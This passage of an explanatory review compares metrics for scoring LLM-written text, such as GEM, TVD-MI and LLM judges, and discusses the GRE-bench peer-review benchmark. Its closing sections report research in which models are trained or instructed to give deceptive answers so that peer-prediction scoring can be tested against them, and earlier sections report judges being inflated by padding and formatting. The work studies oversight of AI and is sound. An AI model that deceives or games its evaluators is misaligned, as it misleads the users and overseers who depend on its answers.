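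Robertson and Koyejo's own metric is TVD-MI, short for total variation distance mutual information. A language model is given two responses and classifies them as coming from the same source or from different sources. The score is the share of same-source pairs it classifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it classifies correctly, minus one. With 90% and 80% correct, the score is 0.7, and guessing gives zero. Unlike GEM, TVD-MI needs no token probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. They used GPT-4o-mini both for TVD-MI and as the judge, which chose the better of two responses.

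| Metric | Domains with d above 0.5 | d on ICLR reviews | Item-level AUC on ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI from log probabilities | 10 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.484 |
| GPPM | 10 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.417 |
| TVD-MI | 10 of 10 | 1.82 | 0.544 |
| Judge with the source | 9 of 10 | 0.26 | 0.483 |
| Judge without the source | 4 of 10 | −1.69 | not given |

On ICLR reviews, the judge that could not see the paper ranked the two groups in the wrong order. It could not check facts, so it gave reviews that misrepresented the paper's method about the same score (0.913) as accurate ones (0.909). When given the paper, the judge scored the accurate reviews higher (0.698 to 0.615). Xu and colleagues' judge also reads the paper, so the weak but positive result of 0.26 is the closer comparison. In the other nine domains, the judge with the source separated the groups better than log-probability MI did.

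The labels are also debatable. Robertson and Koyejo class pedantry and constant unfair comparisons with other work as matters of style, so they count reviews with these traits as good-faith. A judge that gives such reviews lower scores isn't obviously wrong.

Item-level AUC is a harder test. It is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response, so 0.5 is chance. On ICLR reviews, no metric scores much above chance, and GPPM scores clearly below it. In the other domains, log-probability MI scores 0.66 to 0.74 and TVD-MI scores 0.70 to 0.77.

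The makeup of the pairs may partly explain this. The faithful group for each paper has four reviews, one written by a human and three by GPT-4o-mini, so the human review is in half of the faithful pairs but only a quarter of the mixed ones. If reviews by the same model resemble each other more than they resemble a human's, the faithful pairs start at a disadvantage.

TVD-MI has its own weakness in peer review. Once a review contains enough detail to identify the paper, further insight can't make the match much more certain. Low-effort reviews scored 0.894 under TVD-MI, almost the same as faithful ones (0.901) and higher than the human reviews (0.818).

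### How much of this applies to GEM

In one table, Robertson and Koyejo label their log-probability estimator "DoE / GEM", where DoE stands for difference of entropies. Like GEM, it subtracts one log probability from another, but it uses Llama 3.3 70B, and they describe no preprocessing like GEM's. In peer review, they controlled style mainly with a fixed template. The estimator is therefore closer to GEM-raw, and its AUC of 0.484 does not measure GEM's performance. In the class data, preprocessing greatly affected how well the score matched human grades.

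The robustness test changed the capitalization and formatting of summaries of Reddit posts and added characters to them. On average, these changes raised the log-probability MI scores by 0.209 and lowered d by about 2.1. The AUC for these scores fell from 0.689 to between 0.55 and 0.62. TVD-MI's scores also rose, but its AUC stayed above 0.70. The judge that was given the source ended with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67.

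The data processing inequality doesn't rule out such a rise, because it applies only when one response changes and the other stays the same. A pattern that appears in both responses helps a model predict one from the other. GEM's preprocessing would probably remove most such surface patterns, and a candidate in GRE-bench has no control over the peer reviews. Still, the experiment shows that raw token probabilities are easily affected by patterns unrelated to quality.

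### Do newer judges still reward length and style?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot answers. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Norman, Rivera and Hughes caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length, which isn't enough to show that length bias is solved.

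In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) lengthened answers without improving them and measured how much more often a judge chose the longer version than the shorter one. The difference was 44 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12 points. Llama and Gemini both had correlations near zero in Norman and colleagues' test, so a low correlation across ordinary answers evidently doesn't mean that a judge will ignore padding.

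Formatting had a larger effect than length. With the content held constant, four of Soumik's five judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose by 40 to 76 points. GPT-4o had the weakest preference, at 10 points, and was almost neutral about length. Other judges may therefore show more inflation than the modest amount Xu and colleagues found.

The most relevant test, *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), compared 674 human peer reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, with 4,044 rewrites that kept the judgments but changed the wording. Graduate students checked 50 of the pairs, and in 94% of their answers they said both versions gave a paper's authors equivalent feedback. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 of 29 published metrics changed significantly after rewriting, and only six stayed within the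 limits the paper set for a negligible change. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash left 24 of the 29 classifications the same.

Most scores rose after rewriting, with one overall rating up 5.6 points out of 100. The six stable metrics measure concrete things, such as how many insights a review offers or how much of it is criticism. This supports GEM's practice of reducing a review to separate judgments before scoring it. But scores fell on a group of metrics that compare each review with a human-written one, by 1.2 points out of 10 for analytical depth. GEM, which also compares reviews with human ones, gives slightly lower scores after rephrasing, so it could slightly disadvantage reviewers who use a language model to polish their prose.

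Three of GEM's creators made the comparison again in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The LLM judge again agreed best with human ratings, and it could again be manipulated. The most robust metric was a new one that combines TVD-MI's contrast between sources with GEM's attention to separate points. It splits a peer's response into single statements and asks a model whether the candidate response supports each one. It then does the same with a response to an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. Generic remarks tend to support both sets of statements, so they add little to the score.

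## GRE-bench: ranking models by the peer reviews they write

To build GRE-bench, Xu and colleagues had 20 language models review the 300 ICLR 2023 papers from their manipulation tests, all with the same prompt. The required format was a summary, at least four reasons to accept the paper, at least four to reject it, evidence for each reason, and some open questions. They then preprocessed each review with GPT-4o and used Llama 3.1 70B to estimate how much the review helped to predict each of two human reviews of the same paper.

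The models saw less of each paper than a human reviewer does. A parser converted each PDF to plain text, keeping the captions of figures and tables but not their contents, and Xu and colleagues removed the appendices. A model reviewing an experimental paper therefore had to rely on the main text's description of the results. This matters little for comparisons between models, because they all read the same text, but it puts them at a disadvantage against human reviewers.

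### Results for 20 models

The models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. These are 12 of the 20:

| Model | GEM | GEM-S (abstract) | GEM-S (ASSW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.77 | 11.52 | 5.89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.11 | 9.53 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.76 | 9.61 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4o | 20.08 | 7.62 | 2.82 |
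| Claude 2 | 20.04 | 7.17 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.95 | 8.00 | 3.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.28 | 6.31 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 19.27 | 6.88 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.35 | 7.23 | 3.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.28 | 7.23 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.31 | 5.25 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 14.73 | 4.09 | −0.26 |

Claude 3 Opus came first on all three scores and Gemini Pro came last. Within a family, larger models mostly did better. The three Claude 3 models finished in order of size on every score, as did the two Llama 3 models and the two Llama 3.1 models. Newer versions also tended to beat older ones. Xu and colleagues take both patterns as further evidence that GEM works.

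There are exceptions. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released to replace GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored below it on all three measures. It may be the smaller model, but OpenAI has not published either size. Mixtral 8x7B has more than six times as many parameters as the smallest Mistral model but scored slightly lower on GEM (16.86 against 17.21). DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than DeepSeek Chat on GEM but a little better on both versions of GEM-S. Many of the gaps are also small, with less than half a point of GEM separating fourth place from eighth.

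Xu and colleagues also compared the scores with results on other benchmarks. The rank correlation was highest with HellaSwag (0.74 to 0.84), which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. It was low with MATH (0.37 to 0.43), a set of competition problems, and with the coding test HumanEval (0.36 to 0.48). They conclude that reviewing depends more on reasoning than on mathematics or coding. But the correlation with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.73 for both versions of GEM-S. With at most 20 models, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7, so the data provide little evidence about which abilities matter.

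### The human baseline

As a baseline, Xu and colleagues scored a third human review of each paper against the same two references. Several of the larger models beat the human reviews on GEM and GEM-S (abstract). On GEM-S (ASSW), which gives no credit for repeating strengths and weaknesses that a paper's authors state themselves, the human reviews came first, ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Human reviews also came first in the earlier GPPM experiment, with or without the abstract, but the machine reviews there came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

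Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models include in their reviews all the contributions and limitations that a paper's authors mention. A human reviewer leaves many of these out, because writing takes time and the authors already know them. The models gain points for repeating them unless the scoring uses the ASSW synopsis.

The reversal fits this explanation, but it could have another cause. GPT-4o compiled the lists of author-stated points, and it may have picked points that other language models would be more likely to pick than people would. Discounting those points would then lower the models' scores more than the human candidates' scores, even if the models' own criticisms were just as good. Repeating the comparison with lists compiled by people would test this. The human candidates also filled in the same review form as the reference reviewers, which may have led them to comment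 on the same aspects of a paper, while the models followed a different prompt.

Recent studies don't settle whether human or AI reviews are better, though the newest favours AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two other 2026 studies with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. The human lead on GEM-S (ASSW) was measured against models from 2025 and earlier, so it may no longer hold.

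### How much the ranking depends on the scoring models

Xu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluation model. The resulting rankings agree closely with those from the larger model, with rank correlations of 0.93 for GEM, 0.92 for GEM-S (abstract) and 0.90 for GEM-S (ASSW). The 8B model fits on a single modest graphics card, so running the benchmark takes little hardware.

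The scores themselves depend on which model computes them. Claude 3 Opus gets a GEM score of 25.77 from the 70B model and 60.94 from the 8B model. Gemini Pro's GEM-S (ASSW) score is −0.26 with the 70B model, which would mean that its reviews made the references slightly harder to predict, but 9.49 with the 8B model. The scores are therefore only useful for comparing candidates that the same models scored against the same references, not as measurements in nats.

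High correlations can also hide large changes for individual models. Xu and colleagues ran 18 of the models a third time, with the 8B evaluation model and with Llama 3.2 90B instead of GPT-4o doing the preprocessing. The table gives ranks among those 18 on GEM-S (abstract):

| Model | 70B evaluation, GPT-4o preprocessing | 8B evaluation, GPT-4o preprocessing | 8B evaluation, Llama preprocessing |
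|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Gemini Pro | 18 | 18 | 14 |

Claude 2 rises from tenth to second when the evaluation model changes, and Llama 3 70B rises from eighth to second when the preprocessing model changes. Changing the preprocessing model also reverses a result that Xu and colleagues cite in GEM's favour, that Llama 3.1 70B outscores its predecessor, Llama 3 70B. The older model now leads by a wide margin (29.61 to 23.68).

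All three OpenAI models drop two to four places when a Llama model replaces GPT-4o for preprocessing. GPT-4o may summarize reviews more fully when it or a related model wrote them, but three models are too few to establish this, and the Llama models moved both up and down after the switch. Claude 3 Opus ranks first in every run, so its lead is well supported, but the order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

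### Data contamination

Benchmarks lose their value when the answers end up in the training data of the models they test. Xu and colleagues present GRE-bench as a way around this problem, because it can draw on the thousands of new papers and reviews that ICLR publishes every year, and a model cannot have memorized reviews written after its training ended.

The published run doesn't have this advantage. The ICLR 2023 reviews were public by the end of 2022, while Claude 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1 all came out in 2024 or later, so any of these models could have been trained on the reference reviews. Xu and colleagues say the ICLR 2024 reviews were not yet available through the conference's data service when they ran the experiment. Since all 300 papers come from one year, we can't tell from the results whether a model did better on reviews it might have seen.

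Xu and colleagues propose updating the benchmark every year, but no later run seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other researchers have used different measures. For example, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) rates the overall quality of machine-written reviews with a GPT-5 judge that reads the full manuscript.

For a new run, the safest time to collect the models' reviews is after ICLR makes the submissions public and before it releases the official reviews. Anyone who ran the benchmark later would have to leave out models trained after the official reviews appeared and turn off web search so that models couldn't look the reviews up.

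### Machine-written references

Newer reviews avoid contamination, but LLMs may have written some of them. Xu and colleagues warn that GEM needs references that contain original human judgments, because a model has an advantage when scored against references it wrote itself.

Reviewers wrote the ICLR 2023 reviews in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so nearly all of them must be human work. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that the share of ICLR reviews its detector classed as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

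Detectors disagree about how much of this is fully machine-written. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its own method with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined with an LLM | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true origin of these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. But both detectors estimate that fewer than half of the reviews are fully human.

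A reviewer who forms an opinion and has a language model polish the English still gives GEM a human judgment, and preprocessing would remove most of the polish. But if a reviewer uploads the paper and submits whatever comes back, the reference contains the model's judgment, and even a small share of such references could change the ranking. Suppose a model wrote 5% of the references and scores 10 points higher than usual against those. Its average rises by 0.5, which is more than the gap between fourth and eighth place on GEM.

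Removing suspicious reviews would help, and detectors have improved. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) cites research in which earlier detectors mistook up to 40% of fully AI-generated reviews for human work, and finds that newer commercial detectors do substantially better. Conference rules are a weaker safeguard. The organizers of ICLR (2026) required reviewers to disclose any use of language models and enforced the rule largely by flagging reviews that were probably machine-generated. ICML, another large machine learning conference, banned language models for some reviewers in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway.

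GRE-bench must use either old reference reviews, which people wrote but which may be in the models' training data, or new ones, which no model has trained on but which LLMs partly wrote.

### Mistaken references

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students spend 244 hours checking reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They split the reviews into 657 points and called a point misinformed if it was a criticism based on something false or a question that the paper already answered. They found that 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. If the errors were spread evenly, more than half of reviews with five criticisms would contain a misinformed one.

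Errors that candidates are likely to share with a human reviewer distort GEM scores more than errors that only one reviewer makes, which mostly add noise. GRE-bench encourages one kind of shared error. Because the models never see the appendices, they will sometimes ask for a proof or an experiment that is there, and they gain credit whenever a hurried human reviewer has asked for the same thing.

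Language models can't yet reliably remove such points. The eight that Ryu and colleagues tested agreed only moderately with the students about which points were misinformed (a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses no human references. It plants contradictions in existing papers and checks whether a machine-written review identifies them. Because the researchers planted the errors, they know the right answers, which gives them a gold standard for this part of reviewing. But the method can't test whether a reviewer recognizes that a correct result is unimportant.

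### Scoring models against one another

Qiu and colleagues avoid human references in a different way, by using the models' answers as references for each other. Several models answer the same question, and a separate evaluation model scores each pair of answers using GEM's formula. An answer's total score adds up its scores for all the answers it helps to predict, across all evaluation models if there are several.

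The researchers used the score to train a model as well as to evaluate models. First they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then they had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. They scored the answers with SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters. Training the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the training did not use the correct answers. An LLM judge with 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as SmolLM, gave a less effective training signal.

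In a second experiment, honest and deceptive copies of the same model answered the questions, and Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores told them apart. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. The peer prediction score still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. Their explanation is that a weaker evaluation model can work out less of the answer alone, so it depends more on the answer in its prompt, and a misleading answer does more harm to its prediction. The judges had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result concerns relative size and is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do as a judge.

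Qiu and colleagues tested whether honest answers scored well only because they resembled each other and outnumbered the deceptive ones. They repeated the experiment with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found similar trends. But with a 7B evaluation model, deceptive answers scored higher when at least two of the four participants were deceptive. Using a much smaller evaluation model mostly prevented this.

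A stronger evaluation model was not always better at recognizing correct answers. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B evaluation model and −0.16 with a 7B one, while a 7B LLM judge reached 0.24. In GRE-bench, the 8B and 70B evaluation models largely agree, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will on another task.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across topics within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method works better in science and mathematics because models disagree less there about what to expect. Peer review includes checkable claims about proofs and experiments, but also opinions about novelty and importance, on which reviewers often differ. References written by a mix of models might therefore work for scoring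 the checkable claims but not the opinions, and reviews would still score higher for repeating any mistake that most of the models share.
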